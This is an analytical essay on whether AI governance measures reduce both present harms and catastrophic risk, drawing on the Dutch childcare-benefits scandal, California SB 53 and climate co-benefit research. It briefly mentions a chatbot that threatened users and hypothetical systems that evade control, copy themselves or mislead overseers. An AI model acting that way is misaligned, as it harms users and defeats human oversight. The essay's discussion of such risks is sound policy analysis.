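# Which AI governance measures reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk

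## Present harms, catastrophic risk and the claim that one policy can reduce both

AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about which problems should come first. Some focus on damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud and chatbots that harm their users. Others focus on disasters that more capable systems could cause, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that its operators can no longer control. If some rules reduced both kinds of risk, the two camps could support them without settling their disagreement.

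AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4% of the papers in a category they call disengagement, and only 59 papers in the category for work that tries to join the two fields' problems. Automated scoring makes the exact figures unreliable, but the gap is very wide. It persists even though, according to the study, both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

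### The two kinds of risk

A present harm is damage that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy or an injury linked to a chatbot. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-documented case. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and corrects the amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors or fraud.

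Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that had turned out correct with those that had not. The model then checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added one or more points to its risk score for each factor it met. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but received no information about why the score was high. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it scored higher.

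Payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone. A missing signature on a childcare contract could force a family to repay everything it had received. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes and some marriages broke up. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

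Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their detection methods, which rewarded them for accusing people whether or not the accusations were right, and they refused to tell parents what was wrong with their files. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The number of victims is disputed. The state has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a finding by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not really victims. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, and replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing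 every file.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables mass death, enormous damage or permanent loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for this risk. The bill applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

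The definition would cover a small group that wanted to start an epidemic and got the expertise it lacked from a general-purpose model. It would also cover disasters far smaller than those that worry many researchers, who often write of "existential" risk, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. Existential risk is the extreme end of catastrophic risk, and several arguments below concern only that end.

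### Five measures

Lawmakers have five main measures that might address both problems. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when a system causes serious harm or, under some rules, nearly does. In an audit, an outside party examines whether a system or a company meets a stated standard. Liability lets injured people sue for damages, which gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. Compute oversight regulates the computing power used for large models, for instance by attaching legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Evaluation mandates require developers to test what a model can do or tends to do.

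### The common-cause argument

In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics objected that it would distract from present harms. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, argued in response that present harms and extinction risk have the same underlying causes (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023).

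One cause of both present harms and catastrophic risk is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their makers intend. For example, a health-care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody intended it to. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users, and the Dutch tax authorities turned to automation in the name of efficiency.

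Brauner and Chan then argue that the same causes could lead to catastrophe if AI systems become better than people at persuasion, planning and developing technology. If developers still cannot make these systems behave as intended, and competition still pushes organisations to replace people with AI and skimp on tests, AI systems would run much of industry, management and the military. A gap between what developers intended and what the systems pursue could then marginalise humanity or end it.

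This argument supports its claims about past harms with cases that anyone can check, but its claims about the future depend on a projection about capability and competition. The Dutch case also fits the argument less neatly than the paper suggests. The paper says the tax administration replaced human judgment with AI, but a civil servant reviewed the high-scoring files. People also chose to include citizenship as a factor, whereas the health-cost error came from faulty training data. The scandal is therefore good evidence of weak accountability but poor evidence of unreliable design.

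Brauner and Chan compare AI to climate change. They argue that society must deal with several AI risks at once, just as governments must face air pollution and today's natural disasters while also preventing more extreme weather later. This comparison supports working on present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time, but it does not show that a single policy can reduce both. Some climate policies do address both present and future harms. Closing a coal plant, for example, stops its carbon dioxide and soot emissions together, and researchers have measured the result. Brauner and Chan offer no equivalent measurement for AI.

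They do propose four interventions:

- stronger democratic oversight of computing power and data, with governments able to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, backed by a standards body and by agencies that enforce compliance;
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI where the risk is very high, as in lethal autonomous weapons;
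- a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society.

The paper gives some evidence for audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition. It also predicts that audits could catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself, but doesn't demonstrate this. The paper acknowledges that "work to address ongoing harms sometimes differs from work to manage extinction risk", without specifying which work.

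The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list from an organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks, argues that three measures others had proposed to address present harms would also improve safety. Legal liability for developers would help redress misinformation and algorithmic bias, and would also make companies prioritise safety from the start. Closer regulatory scrutiny of development, including training data, would reduce bias and protect copyright; it might also prevent a system from learning the wrong goal, and would slow research into more capable systems. Human oversight of automated decisions would catch biased or false outputs, and would also let people detect and disable a hazardous system in time.

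The list gives no evidence for any of these gains, and the Dutch case casts doubt on the last. There, a person reviewed the risk score before anyone was accused of fraud, but the reviewer could not see the reasons for the score and worked for an agency that needed to recover money, so the review protected nobody. A reviewer in the same position would be even less useful against a system that could mislead its overseers.

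Two years before Brauner and Chan, Stix and Maas (2021) made a different case for cooperation in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a rule and set aside their reasons for wanting it. Such agreements suit situations where people share an urgent practical problem but their underlying dispute looks intractable. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. In AI policy, Stix and Maas think such agreements are possible on norms for publishing risky research, military uses of AI, the integrity of public debate, and protecting citizens from opaque manipulation. For example, someone who fears that criminals will exploit new language models can support the same publication norm as someone who fears the eventual open release of far more advanced ones.

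They acknowledge that such an agreement can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, it can settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything, so they want agreements tied to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also accept that some policy projects will matter to only one group. Their proposal concerns how people who disagree can act together, and a measure that both camps support can still turn out to help neither.

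### Shared causes, risk factors and shared measures

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the two kinds of risk share causes, that present harms make catastrophe more likely, and that the same measure reduces both. The common-cause argument supports only the first claim.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, develop the idea that present harms contribute to catastrophic risk. They take the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a situation that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one, even if it may not cause one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. In one of their causal paths, social media recommender systems maximise the time people spend on a site, which favours angry and divisive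 content. Polarisation grows, legislators stop compromising, and the public no longer agrees on basic facts. When a pandemic arrives, people reject the measures that would contain it, as many did during COVID-19. In another, rivalry between states over AI tempts them to cut corners on safety and raises the danger of war between nuclear powers. In a third, AI surveillance leads to a repressive regime that nobody can remove. None of these paths requires an AI system with human-level general ability.

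Later work has extended the idea. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which is sudden and usually caused by a very powerful system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until they fail. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) examines everyday use of AI, where repeated conversations may slowly change what people believe and how much they rely on it, without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. If that is right, an incident-reporting law would detect little of this harm.

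If this held, a law against AI-driven disinformation would reduce catastrophic risk even if its text never mentioned catastrophe, because there would be less disinformation. When a policy adopted for one problem also improves another, policy researchers call the second gain a co-benefit. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present a hypothesis and a map of paths, and they expressly leave aside the net effect of AI's good and bad influences. Every path has several links, and one weak link makes the final gain small. Disinformation and surveillance are directly on the map, but the wrongful loss of a childcare benefit is connected to it only if one accepts a longer chain that Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) sketch for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In that chain, violations of rights erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and states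 that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They think the chain is about as plausible as the standard stories of AI disaster. They also suspect a bias against such chains, but say this suspicion needs empirical research.

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) makes the most confident case that one measure can work on both risks. The three law professors argue that serious harms of either kind call for oversight at every stage from design to deployment. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. It checks whether the model produces toxic output, and can also reveal how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. They add that developers who face liability for harms such as self-driving car accidents learn to test carefully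 in general. They grant that particular applications need their own rules, but see "little reason to think" that work on one category of risk will impede work on the other.

Red teaming can test for both present harms and catastrophic risk, but it covers catastrophic risk only if someone asks the testers to look for it. Testers whose contract covers only insults and slurs will not find out whether the model can help with a pathogen.

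Two harms can share a cause without one measure reducing both. If a Californian agency ran the Dutch risk model, for example, SB 53 would not cover it. The law covers only "foundation models", meaning models with broad training data and general uses, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A model built to score benefit applications fails both tests, so its developer would owe the state no safety framework or incident reports. Even a covered model could ruin thousands of families without triggering a report, because developers must report only events that involve death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. The law firm Goodwin tells its clients in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy.

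A measure against a present harm can likewise leave catastrophic risk unchanged. Amnesty International wants a ban on nationality data in risk-scoring for law enforcement. Such a ban would have removed the citizenship points from the Dutch model, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that explains how to spread a disease. Weak accountability underlies both dangers, but the term covers many separate gaps, and a law closes only those it is written to address.

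### The case for separate rules

Opponents of joint regulation can build on that example to argue that the two kinds of harm need different safeguards. The Dutch harm came from a narrow scoring model run by a public agency, while the feared catastrophes involve general-purpose models from a few wealthy developers. A parent dealing with the agency needs a reason for the decision, a right of appeal and a ban on discrimination, but protecting the public from a developer's model requires secure storage, tests for dangerous abilities and a plan in case the developer loses control of it. A law that tries to do all of this at once may require a small agency to run pointless tests while letting a large developer satisfy the regulator with paperwork about fairness.

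Present harms also have identifiable victims, who can complain, sue and vote, and whose injuries a court or regulator can examine. Before a catastrophe, there is no victim to bring a case, and afterwards no sum of money may be large enough to compensate for the harm. There is also more evidence of present harms. The number of Dutch victims is disputed, but the tax authorities' files can be reviewed, whereas there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. Stix and Maas trace part of the split between the camps to this difference in evidence. The camps disagree about how much uncertainty is tolerable before governments act, and about whether we can learn anything about future systems from the failures of today's.

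Loi and colleagues argue that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this partnership fails once one side multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, because the result outweighs any present injustice. They object that the 1% is a poll of opinions presented as a measurement, and that rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

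This is a strong objection to a way of ranking problems, but a weaker one to measures that reduce both risks. If a measure helps with both and neither side has to give anything up, nobody has to rank them. Ranking becomes necessary again when a regulator has too few inspectors, or when lawmakers must decide which models to cover and what an auditor should look for. A joint measure can then end up favouring whichever risk its designers care about more, and the other camp gets nothing in return for its support.

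Separate rules would also require a firmer line between the two kinds of risk than exists. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms in the research field, and SB 53 shows that such a boundary is awkward in law. An AI-run cyberattack that kills 51 people meets the bill's definition of catastrophe, but the same attack with 50 dead or injured does not unless it causes enough property damage. It would be odd to need different investigators for those two attacks. The case for separate rules is strongest for substantive rules that address only one danger, like the ban on nationality data. It is weaker for procedures such as reporting, auditing and testing, because lawmakers can widen what a company must report or test for without building a second institution.

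## How climate researchers measure the clean-air gains of climate policy

The direct benefit of a carbon tax is slower warming, and its main co-benefit is cleaner air, which saves lives long before the climate responds. Researchers have estimated this co-benefit since the 1990s, at first under the name "ancillary benefits", and now have a standard way to calculate it. Most of their figures come from models rather than from checking what happened after a policy took effect.

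### Two gains from one fuel

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, along with varying amounts of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Carbon dioxide traps heat, while the other pollutants harm the people who breathe them. The deadliest are PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Some come directly from the chimney and others form in the air, such as when sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate. Nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone, which damages the lungs. A power station that burns less coal emits less of all these substances.

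The climate and clean-air gains arrive in different places and at different times. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so cutting emissions in Ohio slows warming no more there than in Kenya, and the climate takes decades to centuries to respond. Particles and ozone stay mostly within a region. When a coal plant closes, people living near or downwind of it breathe cleaner air almost immediately. *Integrating Air Quality and Public Health Benefits in U.S. Decarbonization Strategies* (Gallagher and Holloway, 2020) describes this contrast in a review of 26 studies of American policies and technologies, from carbon prices to electric cars. Seventeen of the studies estimate health effects, and the other nine estimate only pollution levels.

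Even when carbon dioxide and air pollutants come from the same source, cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide can prevent a lot of deadly pollution or almost none. Burning gas emits a good deal of carbon dioxide but very little sulphur dioxide or soot, so replacing a gas plant with solar panels improves the air much less than replacing a coal plant does. In the studies that Gallagher and Holloway reviewed, renewable energy brought the largest health gains in the Upper Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic, where power companies burned the most coal. It brought the smallest in California, where the one remaining coal plant supplied 0.14% of the state's electricity.

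### From a policy to a sum of money

To put a value on the cleaner air, researchers link several models in a chain. They estimate how the policy changes emissions, how those emissions change the air, how many people breathe that air, how many deaths and illnesses the cleaner air prevents, and what preventing them is worth. Each estimate is an input to the next, so an error in one carries into those that follow.

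Researchers start with two scenarios, one with the climate policy and one without. *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality* (West, Smith and colleagues, 2013) compares a world without climate policy to one in which a global carbon price holds carbon dioxide in 2100 to 525 parts per million instead of 760. Researchers use an economic model to estimate how emissions differ between the scenarios. Some models trace the effects of a carbon price through the whole economy. Others cover only the power sector and use data on fuel prices, power plants and the pollution from each plant to estimate which plants companies would build, close or run at a given hour.

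Estimates of the clean-air gains depend heavily on the baseline, the projected future without the policy. Gallagher and Holloway warn that the choice of base year can strongly affect the result. American coal plants close every year, partly because gas has become cheap, and a study that assumes those plants would have kept running credits the policy with gains that would have happened anyway. West and colleagues assumed that countries tighten their pollution controls as they grow richer, with or without a carbon price. They acknowledge that their baseline may still miss recent cuts in China's sulphur emissions, in which case their estimate of the co-benefit is too high.

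Next, researchers use an atmospheric model to convert emissions into concentrations, the amount of pollution in the air at ground level. The most detailed models simulate wind, weather and chemistry. Simpler ones use ready-made relationships between a source and the places downwind, so researchers can compare many scenarios quickly. With either kind, concentrations fall by much less than emissions. Abel and colleagues, in a study that Gallagher and Holloway discuss, modelled a 12% cut in summer electricity demand across the United States. Power-plant emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide fell by about 13%, but ground-level PM2.5 and ozone fell by only about half a percent, less than a twentieth as much. The atmosphere dilutes what a plant emits, rain and surfaces remove some of it, and the chemistry that forms particles and ozone does not respond in proportion.

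Researchers then lay the map of concentrations over a map of where people live, because a small improvement in air quality over a large city can save more lives than a big improvement over empty land. West and colleagues used a coarse map, with cells more than 200 kilometres from north to south. This averages cities with the countryside around them and probably understates how much pollution city dwellers breathe.

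Researchers convert exposure into deaths with a "concentration-response function", which gives the change in the death rate for each change in a pollutant's concentration. They derive it from studies that compare deaths among people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air. In an invented example, 10,000 of a region's million adults die each year, and cutting PM2.5 by one microgram per cubic metre lowers the death rate by 0.6%. A policy that achieves that cut prevents 60 deaths a year. PM2.5 usually accounts for most of the prevented deaths. In one study of American power-plant standards, the fall in PM2.5 prevented about 3,000 early deaths, ten times as many as the fall in ozone.

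Chang, Hess and colleagues (2017), in *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake*, reviewed 42 modelling studies and found that most had to take the function from health research on a different population. West and colleagues applied functions from the United States to the whole world up to 2100, and caution that this "entails large uncertainties". Their estimate for PM2.5 could be substantially lower if the harm levels off where the air is already very dirty, because cleaning that air would then save fewer people. They also left out illness and everyone under 30, which makes the estimate lower than it would otherwise be.

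The last step converts deaths to dollars using the "value of a statistical life". This reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $74 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7.4 million to prevent one expected death. That is the central value in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, in 2006 dollars. At that value, the 60 deaths in the invented region would be worth $444 million a year.

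Researchers usually assign a higher dollar value to each avoided death where incomes are higher. This convention partly explains the high marginal benefits that West and colleagues found for Europe and North America. The number of avoided deaths, rather than their dollar value, shows where a policy saves the most people.

### What the estimates come to

Analysts divide the value of the avoided deaths by the tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided so that they can compare the result with the cost of cutting a tonne. Nemet, Holloway and Meier (2010), in *Implications of incorporating air quality co-benefits into climate change policymaking*, surveyed earlier studies and found values from $2 to $196 per tonne, with the highest in developing countries. The mean was $49, but with such a wide range it is a poor guide to any single policy. A University of Wisconsin news article about the survey, Sakai's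 *Air-quality improvements offset climate policy costs* (2010), counts 48 estimates and says the benefits "far outweigh" the costs, which proposed policies would limit to under $30 a tonne. The survey's abstract says only that benefits and costs are of a similar order of magnitude.

Parry and colleagues (2014) later calculated an average close to that mean, about $57.50 for the 20 countries that emit the most carbon dioxide, according to *Price versus Quantity versus Hybrid Regulation in the Presence of Co-pollutants*.

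West and colleagues estimated a higher global benefit, between $50 and $380 per tonne. In their model, the carbon price prevents about 0.5 million early deaths a year in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100. Two-thirds of the deaths prevented in 2030 are in China, which has a large population and severe coal pollution. In East Asia that year, the value of the avoided deaths per tonne is 10 to 70 times the cost of the last tonne cut. The estimates for India range from minus $20 to $400 per tonne. The low end is negative because under some assumptions climate policy makes the air slightly worse.

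West and colleagues' results differ from earlier work partly because they counted ozone as well as particles and included pollution that crosses borders. They also assumed that populations would grow, people would become more susceptible to pollution, and rising incomes would increase the value assigned to each life. The researchers think these demographic and economic changes probably explain much of the gap, particularly by 2100. A high figure for the end of the century therefore depends partly on forecasts of population and income.

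Gallagher and Holloway conclude that the health benefits fall between $50 and $250 per tonne, in line with the earlier range. This is not fully independent confirmation, because their chart of values per tonne contains only three studies, one of them by West and colleagues, and Holloway also co-authored the 2010 survey. Studies in this field share models, health data and values of life, so their results can agree and still be wrong.

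How health gains compare with costs depends heavily on the policy. In *A systems approach to evaluating the air quality co-benefits* (2014), Thompson and colleagues linked models of the economy, the atmosphere and health, and found that health gains could offset 26% to 1,050% of the cost of American carbon policies. Flexible policies such as cap-and-trade, where companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits, did better than rules aimed at electricity or transport alone, mainly because they cost less. The health gains also shrank quickly as the policies became stricter. Once the dirtiest plants have closed, each further tonne of carbon costs more to avoid, and avoiding it removes less of the pollution that kills people.

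These results support a fairly confident claim that replacing coal in polluted, crowded regions saves many lives, but they give much weaker support to any exact dollar value. Chang and colleagues similarly consider the 42 studies they reviewed better at showing how climate policy affects health, and on what scale, than at producing accurate estimates. The IPCC's *Co-benefits of greenhouse gas mitigation on air pollution* (2007) had named differences in baselines, air models, health assessment and valuation as a major source of uncertainty.

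### When another rule already covers the pollution

A value per tonne leaves out something that economists care about, which is how governments already regulate the second pollutant. Fullerton and Karney (2018), in *Multiple Pollutants, Co-Benefits, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, model an economy in which a government raises a tax on one pollutant while another is already subject to a tax or a permit scheme. The reasoning rests on a standard rule of welfare economics. For small changes, society's gain is roughly

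(damage per tonne − existing price per tonne) × tonnes avoided,

added up over both pollutants. The existing price is the tax or permit price that companies already pay to emit a tonne.

The rule subtracts the price because the price shows what the next cut will cost. A company that pays $100 for every tonne it emits has already made all the reductions that cost less than $100, so avoiding one more tonne costs it about $100. Society gains $50 if that tonne would have done $150 of damage, but loses $20 if it would have done only $80, even though the air is cleaner.

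Suppose a hypothetical carbon tax cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 100 tonnes, and each tonne does $50 more damage than companies pay for. The direct benefit is 100 × $50, or $5,000. The tax also leads power companies to burn less coal, which cuts their sulphur dioxide emissions by 0.2 tonnes. If each tonne of sulphur dioxide does $20,000 more damage than the existing tax on it covers, the co-benefit is 0.2 × $20,000, or $4,000. The policy is then worth $9,000, and the co-benefit is $40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide cut.

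Now suppose that the government limits total sulphur dioxide with tradable permits instead of a tax, and that companies would emit more without the limit. The power companies still burn less coal, so they no longer need all their permits. They sell the spare ones, and the buyers emit the 0.2 tonnes instead. Total sulphur dioxide does not change, so the second gain disappears.

| Existing rule on sulphur dioxide | Fall in total sulphur dioxide | Damage minus price, per tonne | Co-benefit | Total gain |
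|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax well below the damage | 0.2 tonnes | $20,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Tax equal to the damage | 0.2 tonnes | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Binding cap with tradable permits | 0 tonnes | makes no difference | $0 | $5,000 |

Fullerton and Karney find that a co-benefit can arise only when the other pollutant faces a tax, not when it faces a permit policy. Their earlier working paper, *Multiple Pollutants, Uncovered Sectors, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies* (2014), specifies that permits rule out a co-benefit only while the permit limit binds. If a carbon tax reduced coal use so far that companies had more permits than they could use, the limit would no longer bind, and further cuts would clean the air again. For simplicity, the example assumes that the tax cuts exactly 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in every row, but in the model the size of that cut also depends on whether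 the other pollutant faces a tax or a cap.

A cap on total emissions does not determine where the pollution goes. If a plant upwind of a city sells its permits to one in a thinly populated area, fewer people die even though the total is unchanged, and a sale in the other direction means more people die. The simple rule does not account for this because it assigns the same damage to every tonne.

Co-benefits can still be large. When Fullerton and Karney put plausible numbers for American electricity into their model, the gain from lower sulphur dioxide under a tax was larger than the gain from lower carbon dioxide. A cap can reduce a gain of that size to nothing, even if the carbon tax, the power plants and the chemistry stay the same. The same problem exists in AI governance. If one law already makes a developer run a safety test, a second law that requires the same test adds no safety, however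 useful the test is.

### Modelled gains and observed ones

The Lancet Pathfinder Commission, an international group of health and climate researchers, set out to compare modelled predictions with what policies have achieved. Its report, *Pathways to a healthy net-zero future* (Whitmee, Green and colleagues, 2023), collected 57 studies that gave figures for both greenhouse gases and health. The studies covered 200 separate actions, of which 178 (89%) had only modelled results. The Commission also searched separately for policies that had been carried out and had measured health gains, but found few cases despite what it calls extensive searching.

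Even those cases rely on a lot of modelling. Between 2005 and 2016, American power companies closed 334 coal-fired units and opened 612 gas-fired ones, and the Commission reports an estimated 22,563 fewer early deaths, with a confidence interval from 16,896 to 43,428. Researchers can count the closures from records, but they have to estimate the avoided deaths because nobody can identify the people who would have died had the plants stayed open. The figure also measures the effect of closing coal plants for any reason. To credit it to climate policy, researchers would have to show how many plants would have closed anyway because gas was cheap.

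The evidence on Tokyo's programme for company vehicles has a different gap, because it covers only emissions. Firms with 30 or more vehicles must file plans and report their fuel use every year. From 2016 to 2021, their emissions fell by 440,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 1,367 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 49 tonnes of particles. These figures come from fuel consumption, vehicle types and mileage, and the Commission gives no figure for health. The evidence also does not establish how much of the fall the programme caused.

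A randomised trial in the Australian state of Victoria has the strongest design in the report. It insulated and draught-proofed 984 low-income homes, some before winter and the rest after, and compared the two groups over the same three months. The upgraded homes were a third of a degree warmer and used less gas and electricity, which saved about 0.2 tonnes of greenhouse gases per home. Their residents reported less breathlessness and better mental health, and their health care cost an average of A$3,394, against A$4,172 in the other group. Asthma control and the symptoms of chronic lung disease did not differ significantly. The trial shows that researchers can measure climate and health gains together, but the residents benefited from warmer homes rather than cleaner outdoor air, so researchers cannot use it to check the figures for a carbon tax.

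Cleaner cooking stoves are the clearest example of how modelled health gains can exceed those in real households. They had the largest median health gain of any group of actions in the Commission's review, 1,279 years of life saved per 100,000 people each year, according to studies from India. But many families keep using the old stove alongside the new one, and smoke drifts in from outside. As a result, most clean-fuel programmes have not cut PM2.5 in the home even to the World Health Organization's interim target of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. A model based on families switching completely will overstate the gain, even if its medical data are perfect.

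Whitmee and colleagues think that large modelling studies probably overstate potential gains, especially in research on diet. For air pollution, they also see errors that understate the gains. Newer research has found harm at concentrations that earlier studies treated as safe, and some older models ignored pollution that drifts across borders.

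## How climate researchers find trade-offs, and a test for AI measures

Some climate policies have made the air dirtier, and some clean-air rules have added to global warming. These are trade-offs, in which a policy eases the problem it was meant for but worsens another. The clearest cases involve diesel cars, smokestack scrubbers, wood heating and ship fuel. The methods researchers used to find and measure these trade-offs also suggest what to ask about an AI measure.

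### Four climate conflicts

Diesel cars use less fuel than petrol cars, so European governments tried to cut carbon dioxide emissions by promoting them, mainly through lower taxes on diesel. In the early 1990s about 10% of cars in both Europe and Japan ran on diesel. By 2010 the share was 35% in Europe and 1.4% in Japan. *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom* (2013) estimates that Europe had about 45 million more diesel cars than it would have had without this support, assuming the share would otherwise have settled near 15%.

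Diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol engines, and the high fuel pressure that made newer diesels efficient increased these emissions further. On the road, the cars emitted four to seven times as much as in official tests. In *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars on air quality*, Jonson, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues (2017) estimated how many early deaths these emissions caused in 2013. They ran the same air-pollution model four times, with diesel cars and vans emitting their actual amount, the legal limit, the same amount as petrol cars of the same age, and nothing. By comparing actual emissions with none, they attributed almost 10,000 early deaths in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland to the diesel vehicles' emissions. Meeting the legal limits on the road would have prevented about half of these deaths, and matching the emissions of petrol cars would have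 prevented about 80%.

The climate gain was small. New diesel cars emitted 5% to 10% less carbon dioxide than new petrol cars between 1995 and 2005, but only 1.5% less in 2010, partly because diesel engines had become much more powerful. Refineries also emitted more carbon dioxide to meet the demand for diesel, and diesel cars without filters emitted soot, which warms the air by absorbing sunlight. *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom* concludes that these effects more than cancelled the savings. This conclusion depends on how one compares soot, which stays in the air for days, with carbon dioxide, which stays for a century or more. Even on a comparison more favourable to diesel, Europe's switch reduced warming only slightly and caused thousands of deaths a year.

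Scrubbers are a much milder case. A scrubber washes a coal plant's exhaust gas, usually with limestone and water, and can remove up to 95% of the sulphur dioxide. It runs on electricity from the plant, which therefore burns more coal for every unit of power it sells. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Overlooked CO2 emissions induced by air pollution control devices*, estimated that pollution controls at Chinese coal plants added 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000 and 51.7 million in 2020. The 2020 figure is about as much as Qinghai province emits, and scrubbers accounted for about 80% of it. The true figure for 2020 could be from 35 to 70 million tonnes, because few plants publish how much electricity their equipment uses.

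Even 51.7 million tonnes is only 1.19% of the carbon dioxide from Chinese coal power. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that emission controls at these plants prevented more than 1.4 million early deaths between 2005 and 2020. The IPCC (2007) relays a more serious concern that cleaning up coal plants could lead countries to keep them longer. If scrubbers keep a plant running for ten more years, those years add far more carbon dioxide than the scrubbers do.

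Wood is nearly carbon-neutral if new trees absorb as much carbon as the fire releases. European climate strategies have favoured it for heating, according to *Assessing synergies and trade-offs between climate change mitigation and air quality effects* (Zauli Sajani, Bastos and colleagues, 2025). ETC/ACM's *Contribution of residential combustion to ambient air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions* (2015) attributes the growth of home wood burning to subsidies, the rising cost of other fuels and wood's green image. But small stoves burn wood incompletely and release fine particles (PM2.5) where people live. Homes contribute on average 27% of the PM2.5 in European cities, and almost all the particles they emit directly come from wood and other biomass.

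The British government foresaw the problem in its Low Carbon Transition Plan of 2009, which concluded that an unmanaged switch to wood heating would harm health more than all the plan's other changes would improve it, at a net cost rising to £2.6 billion in 2022. A modern wood boiler may reduce air pollution if it replaces an old coal stove, but will increase it if it replaces gas. Some European authorities now ban wood burning, which others subsidised. IEEP's *Improving air quality with residential heating policies* (2026) includes such bans in a collection of measures for cities to copy.

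Conversely, a health rule can worsen global warming, as with the limit on sulphur in ship fuel. Ships burning high-sulphur fuel produce sulphate particles, which harm people's lungs and hearts but also cool the planet. The particles reflect sunlight and brighten clouds by spreading their water over more, smaller droplets. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit from 3.5% to 0.5%.

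Before the rule took effect, Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues predicted in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (2018) that it would cut early deaths from ship pollution by about 137,000 a year, from 403,000 to 266,000. They also predicted that it would remove about 80% of the cooling from ships' particles. Their death estimates are much higher than earlier ones, partly because they assumed that harm rises in a straight line with pollution.

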